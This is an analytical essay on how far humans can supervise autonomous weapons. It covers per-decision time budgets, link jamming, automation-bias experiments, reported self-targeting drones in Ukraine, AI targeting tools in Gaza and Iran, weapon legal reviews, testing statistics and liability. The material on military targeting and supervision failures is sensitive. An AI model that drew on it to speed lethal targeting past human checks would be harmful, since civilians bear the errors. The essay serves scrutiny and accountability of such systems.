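### Thirty-six seconds

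Suppose the fighting picks up and each of the 200 robots proposes a target every 20 minutes. That makes 600 proposals an hour, or 100 for each supervisor, so each decision gets 36 seconds. In general, if *N* robots each propose a target every *T* seconds and *S* supervisors share the work,

> time per decision = *S* × *T* ÷ *N*,

which here is 6 × 1,200 ÷ 200 = 36.

| Supervisors on duty | Each robot proposes a target every | Time per decision |
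|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 6 | 1 hour | 1 minute 48 seconds |
| 6 | 4 hours | 7 minutes 12 seconds |
| 6 | 5 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 12 | 20 minutes | 1 minute 12 seconds |
| 50 | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 12 seconds |

The bottom row is more realistic than it looks, because six people covering the whole day in three shifts leaves only two on duty at any time. Giving each decision five minutes would take 50 people per shift, or 150 in all. With that many supervisors for 200 robots, the army would not need many fewer soldiers.

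Thirty-six seconds is enough to recognise a tank but very little time to assess the pickup truck, because the supervisor has to look at the four men, check what is behind them and perhaps ask another unit whether it knows the vehicle. Going through all four of Sari's parts of verification would leave an average of nine seconds for each. Real armies may sometimes have worked as fast. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports from Gaza of approvals in as little as twenty seconds, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reporting was probably wrong.

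The workload can also rise well above the average, because proposals come in bunches. If a column of vehicles appears and 30 robots propose targets at once, each supervisor gets five. At 36 seconds each, the last decision comes three minutes after the first proposal. If the robots attack unless vetoed within 60 seconds, each supervisor can finish only one review in time, and the other 24 attacks go ahead without a completed review. Under an approval rule, those 24 robots would wait. Even without bunching, a supervisor who used the full 36 seconds every time would have no time left for harder cases or breaks.

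Several robots will often propose the same truck, and better software can merge those proposals into one. It can also sort out proposals that fall within the limits set in advance. If four fifths of the 600 proposals were tanks within those limits, the supervisors would have 120 left to review, with three minutes for each. But the sorting depends on the same classifier whose mistakes the supervisors are supposed to catch, so they would never see a tractor misclassified as a tank.

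Armies, however, buy these systems largely to do more with fewer people. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, describe an American corps whose 20-person team used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The software may help those 20 make better decisions by sparing them drudgery. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly argues that AI could, in a perfect world, free people to spend more time on choices such as whether an attack complies with the law. That depends on commanders leaving them the time instead of asking for more targets.

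### When the enemy jams the link

A jammer can cut off the command post from the robots. If it works for 40 minutes and the robots still propose 10 attacks a minute, they produce 400 proposals that no supervisor sees. Under a veto rule, an attack goes ahead unless a supervisor objects, so the robots carry out all 400. If 5 per cent of the proposals are wrong, the robots make 20 attacks on the wrong target, and the supervisors learn about them afterwards.

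Under an approval rule, the robots stop firing instead. This protects the villagers from the robots, but the enemy can then take the road with a jammer and a few trucks. Commanders know this, and it is one of the main military reasons for wanting robots that decide for themselves. Unfortunately, the army then relies most on autonomy when humans cannot supervise the robots and only the ethics code governs them.

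The best compromise is probably to restrict in stages what the robots may attack when they lose contact. The command post could send a short signal every few seconds, and a robot that missed several in a row would switch to a narrower list of targets, such as tanks with nobody else nearby. After half an hour without contact, it would hold its fire. A patient enemy could gain some ground this way, but the restrictions would limit how much harm an unsupervised force can do.

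A partial failure of the communication link is harder to notice than a complete one. Live video needs far more bandwidth than a stop order, so heavy interference may freeze the video while the stop button still works. The screen would still show the robot as connected. An enemy who could forge messages would be a worse problem, because a false approval would look like human control in every record of the attack.

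### How people check a machine's advice

Even with time, information and a good communications link, supervisors may accept what the machine proposes without question, which psychologists call automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from hostile targets. Human error also contributed, and established practice made the automated settings the default.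 Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as the opposite case. By their account, the cruiser's combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. A rule that people should always trust the machine would have saved the airliner, but the opposite rule might have saved the Tornado.

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on the subject, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They changed it 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those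 with middling knowledge and 16 per cent for those who knew most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people defer to it more, before further knowledge makes them defer less.

But the 23 per cent includes sensible deference as well as blind deference, because people who are nearly guessing have good reason to listen to advice. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 aircraft right out of five, when tossing a coin would have given 2.5.

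*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more worrying result. In the first experiment, 135 people played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians, for about two thirds of a second each. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. After hearing a robot's opinion, they could change their answer and had to decide whether to fire a missile. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. They were not told that the robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent.

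Holbrook and colleagues had reminded the participants that mistakes could kill children, the robot had told them it was fallible, and they had as long as they liked to decide. More time could not have helped much, because the marks were gone and there was nothing left to check, whereas people in the easier rounds of the aircraft experiment could compare the picture with a guide. This suggests that a supervisor who has only the robot's judgment to go on will tend to accept it, whether the decision takes 36 seconds or ten minutes.

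Experiments with military participants are less discouraging. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested a close replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports algorithm aversion in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. An article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), apparently by the same researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, but warned against relying on a single study.

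This is probably the best evidence available on real military users, and it is a reason for caution about assuming that every operator will approve whatever the machine proposes. However, an operator who dislikes a machine's advice won't necessarily catch its mistakes. A supervisor who refused one proposal in five at random would look sceptical but would be no more likely to stop a mistaken strike than a sound one. And if detailed explanations make people more willing to approve strikes, they may approve more of the bad ones as well.

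Advisers can also change what people think is right. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot assistant or a human one. The cadets then faced an imaginary war, with options that ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which was to sacrifice the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer, 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed again.

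No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because someone asked them again. The robot was still about as persuasive as the human. A robot's persuasiveness matters more because an army can give all its supervisors the same assistant, and six people who would otherwise have disagreed may all lean the same way.

### Training and better screens

Defenders of supervision reply that these are faults of training and design, which armies know how to fix. Their best evidence comes from Kahn and colleagues, who gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country sample. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians.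 For only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for other differences. The cadets also changed their minds nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, which is what an army would want.

If 5 per cent of the 600 hourly proposals on the road are wrong, supervisors who let through 8.3 per cent of those 30 would allow about 2.5 wrongful attacks an hour. At 18.2 per cent, they would allow about 5.5. A course that halves the number of mistakes is well worth its cost. But the remaining wrongful attacks would still be terrible, and supervisors might do worse than the cadets, who had an easier task than judging a truckload of strangers.

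Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear whether training made the difference. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They were already much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice against 52 per cent for the other group, although the difference in results remained after adjusting for this. They also took the test three years later than the other group, when AI was more familiar.

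Kahn and colleagues found that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials respectively. These figures look too high. The advice was right in only about half of the trials, so the cadets' figure would mean they rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. The most likely explanation is that the count includes people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether training cures aversion to AI advice.

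On-screen explanations have a mixed record in helping people judge an AI's advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), an experiment that did not involve the use of force, people switched to the AI's answer 48 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong. Wrong advice misled 32.3 per cent of those who had used AI before and 40.2 per cent of those who had not. With one kind of explanation, inexperienced people followed the AI in 76.7 per cent of cases when it was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong, so the explanation was very persuasive but did little to help them spot errors.

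Improving the robots does not solve this either, and may make it worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. If the road unit's software were wrong once in 1,000 proposals, a supervisor handling 100 an hour would see one error every ten hours, on average, and would learn from the correct proposals in between to expect the software to be right.

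One remedy, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends, is to train people on cases that the trainers know to be wrong. An army could also include such cases in supervisors' daily work. If one proposal in 50 were a planted error, with no robot able to fire on it, each supervisor would see about 16 in an eight-hour shift. That would keep supervisors alert, and within weeks the army would know what share of these errors each one catches. If the share were one in three, a commander who said the robots were under human supervision would also have to disclose that supervisors miss two-thirds of the planted errors.

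## How much robotic forces decide for themselves today

No army is known to publish a figure like that for its own supervisors. As of late 2026, most military robots don't need such supervisors yet, because a person steers each machine or picks its target. The exceptions are mainly defensive guns that shoot at missiles, a few older weapons such as the Harpy, and some of the newest drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Most public information about the new drones comes from their manufacturers and from governments at war, and both have reasons to exaggerate.

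### Drones that finish an attack by themselves

A drone that needs its pilot until the last second fails if the enemy jams the radio link, so engineers have automated the end of the flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small attack drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot flew the drone, which carried no explosive, towards a car that an employee of the manufacturer was driving, and selected the car as the target. Once the drone had locked on, he let go of the control stick, and it flew to the car without him. The software can take over for the last 500 metres.

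A person finds, identifies and selects the target, and the drone completes the attack, much like the fire-and-forget missile that American policy treats as semi-autonomous. The pilot's decision is slightly out of date by the time the drone arrives. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, the drone takes 18 seconds to fly 500 metres. If the link has failed, nobody can call off the attack in that time, even if the driver of the target vehicle gets out with his hands up. Artillery shells, which nobody calls autonomous, have the same problem, often for longer.

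A software change could take the choice of target away from the pilot. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes the Lupynis, told NPR that AI of this kind can also choose a target without a human, although the head of his test team said that people select the targets for the company's drones. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. Its AI helps pick out a particular target, locks on and guides the drone to it, with or without a pilot. It is unclear who chooses the target, since "without a pilot" could mean only that nobody is steering.

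In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described Russia and Ukraine as still racing to automate targeting. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. Azhnyuk was more confident, claiming in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that thousands of automated interceptor drones could be in place by the end of 2026, while a Ukrainian deputy defence minister said only that the country had "partly implemented" the technology in some devices.

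### Drones that choose what to hit

Two reported attacks in Ukraine went further than the Lupynis does:

| | Lupynis | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | "Terminator" test, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the place | Pilot | Operators, before launch | Crew, before launch |
| Who chooses the target | Pilot | Drone, among objects at the site | Drone |
| Who steers at the end | Drone | Drone | Drone |
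| Main evidence | A reporter watched an unarmed test | Wreckage that Ukrainian experts examined | One drone developer's account |

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, Ukrainian experts said the drone had no antenna for communicating with an operator. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. An Nvidia minicomputer costing a few hundred dollars apparently made the targeting decisions. It was not encrypted, so the experts could see its terrain images and the code that showed what kinds of object it would attack.

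The Insider reports that operators had sent the drone to that particular petrol station, and that its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, only had to choose an object there. It also reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target. The three people therefore seem to have died because the drone flew badly, which could also happen with a human pilot, and not because the software mistook them for something else.

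This drone was fully autonomous under the American definition because it selected its own target after launch, though Sparrow doubts the label. It had no antenna, so no one could supervise it. The people who sent it bear much of the blame, because a petrol station in a city is an obvious place to find civilians.

The evidence is fairly good but comes mostly from one side. Reporters saw the remains of two similar drones containing Nvidia modules, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the modules. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the *Times* article, and the description of the code comes from the Ukrainian experts. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones over the city since May. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces near Pokrovsk intercepted an earlier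 Russian model in October 2025, the V2U, which also identified and selected its own targets.

The evidence for the 2024 test is much weaker. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten Ukrainian drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human input. The only evidence is the account of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who told *New Scientist*, "Everything it sees will be killed". UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that operators later flew other drones over the area and, according to Kokhanovskyy, found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. He isn't a disinterested witness, and Kyiv has not confirmed his statements.

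If he described the drones accurately, they did not distinguish between a fighter, a medic and a man trying to surrender. Anyone the law protects would have been safe only outside the area the drones were attacking.

Ukraine's rules are unclear. UNITED24 Media, a site linked to the Ukrainian government, reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of interception, but also that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal says that Ukraine forbids any use of AI in the final stage, which can't be right if dozens of units use the Lupynis. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests, but the tests are hard to reconcile with a ban unless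 it exempts experiments.

Meduza reported in August 2026 that both armies had so far used machine vision widely only after an operator had chosen the target. Drones that choose their own targets therefore exist but are still rare, and Azhnyuk's forecast of thousands looks optimistic.

Claims of this kind from other wars are harder to assess. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that could attack without a data link, but did not establish that one had killed anyone in that mode. Both sides in Sudan's civil war have used drones heavily, but there seems to be no well-documented public case of any of them choosing its own target.

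### Ground robots and the captured trench

Ukraine's ground robots look more like the force in the proposal because they replace soldiers. On 13 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry for the first time in the war (Euromaidan Press, *No infantry*, 2026). He added that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) misdates the announcement to April 2025.

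The monthly figures in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) add up to 24,543 robot missions for January to March, and the ministry counted 25,143 in August alone. All of these were logistics and evacuation missions, in which robots carried ammunition, water and food to the front and brought wounded soldiers back. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, calls the roughly 9,000 missions in March "armed", which does not match the ministry's description. Using robots instead of porters and stretcher-bearers probably saves many lives, but it has no bearing on whether a machine should decide to kill.

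404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* noted that Zelensky did not specify which operation had captured the position. DroneXL, relying on the *New York Times*, identifies the assault in his video as one in the Kharkiv region in July 2025. Ground robots carrying explosives drove towards a Russian trench while an aerial drone dropped a bomb. One robot exploded at the trench and the others waited. Two Russian soldiers then held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and the Ukrainians took them prisoner.

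People were operating these machines remotely, so the attack shows that robots can take a position, but not that they can decide whom to attack while doing it. It also supports the case for remote control over autonomy, because the operators could safely wait when the sign appeared.

A second operation, in February 2026, was less reassuring. Operators in a city far from the front used ground robots to attack a school in Kupiansk where Russian troops had taken shelter. The building collapsed with at least nine soldiers inside. One crawled out, and an aerial drone killed him. The lawfulness of that last attack depends on whether he was too badly hurt to fight or was trying to surrender. Remote control leaves that judgment to a person, but it can be hard to make on a screen.

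Armed ground robots are still unusual. Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer that has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots, says "a very small number" of them fight, although combat missions are increasing every month (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*). DroneXL reports that most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or Russian fire destroys them, and that soldiers still have to hold a position once robots have cleared it. At that rate, a unit of 200 robots holding a road for a month would need about 6,000 fresh batteries or replacement robots. These practical limits alone mean such a unit is a long way off, apart from any ethical concerns.

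Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, reports that Fedorov called in September for an army of robots at the front and a confirmed battlefield result from a humanoid robot within six months. An American company is testing two humanoid robots in Ukraine, and the Chinese military is reportedly working on its own. Parakilas thinks wheeled and tracked robots are still cheaper, simpler and probably more likely to survive.

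### Defences that fire faster than people can

Israel's Trophy system protects tanks in roughly the way the Phalanx protects ships. Its radar detects an incoming rocket and the system fires at it within a fraction of a second. The crew decides when to switch Trophy on, but no one could approve each shot in time. The evidence about these systems is better than the evidence about the new drones because manufacturers and armed forces have described them openly for years.

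Interceptor drones extend this kind of defence to cheap attack drones. UNITED24 Media reports success rates of up to 95 per cent with AI assistance and credits interceptors with nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills. An interceptor that picks the wrong drone usually destroys only a machine, so automating it is much less objectionable. The Patriot accidents in 2003 show that this is true only when no crewed aircraft are nearby.

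### Software that recommends targets in Gaza

Israel's best-known AI systems in Gaza are decision-support systems that do not fire weapons themselves, and an officer formally approves or vetoes each target. Küsters and Conradie name three: the Gospel, which recommends places to bomb; Lavender, which marks people as suspected fighters; and Where's Daddy, which helps the army find them at home. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that Israel has used four digital tools that rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

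How much the officers really decided is in dispute. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked, mostly to check that the target was a man, and that the army knew about 10 per cent of the markings were wrong. Küsters and Conradie cite Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, who put the share of legitimate targets at around 90 per cent. Her figure may well come from the same interviews, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation. The magazine also reported that Lavender had at one point marked 37,000 people. A 10 per cent error rate would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

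The Israeli army denied most of this. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reporting. The army could settle much of the argument by releasing records of how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected.

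The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war the army set a ceiling of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. The army replied that it assesses proportionality separately for every strike. If the officers were right, this ceiling is the closest known real equivalent of the table in Arkin's prototype, and it shows how little a ceiling protects civilians when commanders set it high. A strike at the upper limit would kill 20 civilians and one fighter, so about 95 per cent of the dead would be civilians even if Lavender had identified the fighter correctly. The limit people chose would therefore affect the civilian death toll much more than the software's error rate.

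### Claude and the strikes on Iran

The United States began a large air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, American forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to identify priority targets and help select weapons. At the time, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute about the model's safeguards. Senior officials credited AI-enabled targeting with much of the campaign's speed and scale.

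In terms of the five steps, the software helped to find and identify targets and suggested how to attack them. According to Small Wars Journal, American practice leaves the final decision to a human, and Küsters and Conradie agree that people had formal authority over each target. As in Gaza, the public does not know how long these people took to decide or how often they rejected a target.

On the first day, a strike hit an elementary school. Iranian media reported 175 deaths, most of them children. Küsters and Conradie write that it appears "increasingly certain" that Claude identified the school as a target. Their sources don't justify that confidence: they cite a newsletter post and a *Guardian* article whose headline says that AI "got the blame" and that the truth is "far more worrying". An investigator would need to know who or what first put the school on a target list, how old that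 information was, and what the person who approved the strike could see. Even if Claude recommended the school as a target, a person had the authority to reject it.

Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses to work very fast can't then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. This applies to any army with such software. British forces say that ASGARD, a prototype they tested in Estonia in 2025, can cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. This does no harm if the time is saved by sending photographs faster, but it may do harm if people spend less time examining them.

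### American and Chinese drone programmes

In 2023 the United States announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It reportedly fell well short. A later programme, Drone Dominance, aims to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones. The number of drones is a poor guide to how many decisions they will make, because a pilot can fly a cheap drone by hand, and a drone that navigates by itself may still need a person to choose its target.

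The American programme closest to a coded ethics is probably the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. Small Wars Journal reports that the programme emphasises "compliance by design", or building legal and operational limits into the aircraft from the start. But its designers want to automate sensing and coordination while people keep the final decision to use force, whereas Arkin designed his governor for a machine that makes that decision itself.

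China and Russia have publicly demonstrated drone swarms, according to Human Rights Watch. A demonstration can show that many drones can fly together without colliding, but not who would authorise them to attack or whether anyone could stop them all. China's arrangements for authorising and stopping swarm attacks are largely unknown.

### Limits without an ethics code

No weapon in service is publicly known to carry an ethics code in Arkin's sense. Some could have one in secret, since armies rarely publish their software, but a government with a working version would have good reasons to advertise it. The known weapons have simpler limits. People restrict where and how long a weapon may search, give it a list of targets or signals, and sometimes add an abort function like the Harpy's.

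In Arkin's notation, most of these weapons have something like a set of obligations, *O*, and almost no prohibitions, *F*. The Zaporizhzhia drone had a list of objects to attack, but nobody has reported finding a rule in it about what to spare. It seems to have had a picture of a propane tank and no encoded laws of war to interpret, though Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports analysts' concern that such weapons leave machines to interpret them.

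A lack of computing power probably does not explain why these prohibitions are missing. Arkin's prototype ran its rules on 2009 computers, and a camera and computer that can recognise a propane tank could very likely recognise people standing next to it. Whoever programmed the drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently did not include a check that would make it turn away if it detected people at a petrol station. Such a check would be far from a full ethics code and would miss anyone inside a building, but it would make a drone much less dangerous to people at the station.

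## Legal review, testing and responsibility for unlawful killings

Russia had a legal duty to review the Zaporizhzhia drone before its first mission, and a lawyer reviewing it could have insisted on a check for people. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a weapon. Armies usually keep these reviews secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Russia did one.

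### Who reviews a weapon

The treaty leaves the review procedure to each state. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) says that a standing committee, a single official or even a commander in the field may carry out the review, provided they know enough international law. For a weapon that uses AI, reviewers also need engineers to explain the test results, which probably rules out most field commanders.

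The reviewer checks whether any specific rule bans or restricts the weapon and then whether its expected use would break a general rule such as distinction. The review covers all of the state's international obligations, including human rights and environmental law, but not possible misuse of the weapon. No treaty specifically bans armed ground robots, so a reviewer of the road unit would mostly apply the general rules, and the result would depend on where and when the robots fight.

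A reviewer can therefore approve a weapon with conditions. In Buchan's example, which is very close to the road unit, an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist for its use. For the road unit, the list might allow attacks on tanks by day and require a supervisor's approval for any attack on people. Such conditions protect people only if commanders receive the list and have enough staff to follow it.

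Software can need a legal review even if it doesn't fire a weapon. Buchan counts Israel's Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy as "means of warfare", which Article 36 covers, because they help find targets. A program that only maps terrain would not qualify. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so an American program like Lavender might not be reviewed. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* points out that states still have to decide which of their many military uses of AI to review.

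More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Others may do so secretly. In *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) used a questionnaire to describe the procedures of nine countries: Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol but conduct reviews, the United States as a matter of policy.

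No international body checks the results of legal reviews, and SIPRI (2015), the Stockholm peace research institute, found no established standards for conducting them. The army that wants the robots therefore also decides whether they are lawful. A state that buys them abroad must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's. This rule is useful if the buyer has engineers who can do the work. The expert group at the Geneva talks has encouraged states to share information about their reviews, though in what the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes* calls "muted language".

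Reviewers may also disagree about the same system. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores the human control over an imaginary network-defence program that has a public legal review, logged actions and a kill switch. The program scored about 0.91, high enough to pass except against wholly civilian targets. Three independent raters all scored it below the threshold.

### When an update makes a weapon new

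If engineers correct a flaw in all 200 robots, the army may have to put them through legal review again as new weapons. Buchan thinks a changed weapon needs a new review only if the change is material. Making a drone lighter to save fuel is not material, but modifying a defensive cyber program so that it pursues attackers into their own networks is. He rejects the view that AI weapons need continuous review. Australia, by contrast, plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life.

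Buchan's test is sensible for airframes but hard to apply to a classifier. Retraining a classifier on a few thousand new pictures may change which people the robots shoot, even if its purpose and every written rule stay the same. Nobody can tell whether such a change is material without testing the new version. A reasonable compromise would be to rerun a fixed set of tests after every update and repeat the legal review if the results or the mission change. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines that act in the physical world, recommends recording who approved each change, which assumptions they reconsidered and what evidence supports continued use.

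Software that learns during a mission is harder to review. If each robot learns from what it sees, the army will soon have 200 slightly different weapons that the reviewer has never examined. The army could avoid this by freezing the software during missions and training a copy at headquarters. Arkin's ethical adaptor is less of a problem, because it changes the robot's behaviour only by tightening its limits.

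### A thousand trials without an unlawful attack

Most reviews of such weapons will depend on test results. Suppose the road unit's software goes through 1,000 independent trials, each of which gives it a chance to attack unlawfully, and it never does. If the true rate of unlawful attacks is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

> *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

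After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For any large number *n* of trials without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

This is less reassuring given how many decisions the unit makes. If each of the 200 robots decides ten times a day whether to attack, the unit makes 60,000 decisions in a 30-day month.

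| Trials without an unlawful attack | Highest rate consistent with them | Unlawful attacks a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 180 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 18 |
| 180,000 | 0.0017% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. Supervisors might also stop some of the attacks. But 1,000 trials without a failure are not enough to tell a harmless force from one that attacks unlawfully six times a day. One failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.47 per cent, or more than 280 attacks a month.

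The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which is rarely true. If the testers ran 50 trials in each of 20 simulated villages, they learned much less about how the software would perform in a new village than in those 20. Even if the software passed in all 20, it could still fail in as many as 14 per cent of villages (1 − 0.05^(1/20)).

The trials also may not resemble the battlefield. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. More trials in the forest would shrink the figure in the table without revealing the problem. An enemy will also look for inputs that the testers never tried. Buchan mentions that someone could alter a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military transport.

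*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, predicts that weapons with AI will have the same faults as self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and failures that stay hidden for a long time. It recommends rigorous testing rather than an outright ban. A car company can test on the roads its cars will use, among drivers who aren't trying to make them crash, but an army can't test its weapons in the actual war, against an enemy trying to defeat them, until the war starts. In Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey complain that militaries and their suppliers have frequently set testing aside to get systems into use faster.

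### A farmer at dusk

Suppose the test results satisfy the reviewer, and the robots hold the road under a rule that lets them fire unless a supervisor objects within 60 seconds. One evening, a farmer walks home with a hoe on his shoulder. A robot classifies him as a fighter with a λ of 0.97, just above the threshold. The supervisor is busy with another robot's proposal and doesn't object in time, so the robot kills the farmer, although no one intended to kill a civilian.

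The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Unless the treaty says otherwise, a person is guilty only if they meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Being aware of a risk is generally not enough. National criminal law and military discipline often cover carelessness too, with lighter penalties.

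The **supervisor** is therefore not a war criminal on these facts. If she had recognised the farmer and let the minute run out, a prosecutor could argue that she intended his death, since her job was to prevent it. If she was chatting to a colleague, her army could punish her for neglecting her duty. But she was handling 100 proposals an hour, and it would be unfair to blame her for a workload that someone else set. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people who work with robot swarms, cites an argument that requiring a human in the loop can move responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff. That is a risk here because she is the only person named in connection with the shot.

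A **commander** can be held criminally responsible by two legal routes. The first is direct liability, which applies if she sent the robots out to kill villagers. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia went somewhat further in the case of General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, holding that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, though negligence could not. On that standard, a commander who knew that the classifier was nearly useless at dusk and left the robots on anyway would be at serious risk of conviction.

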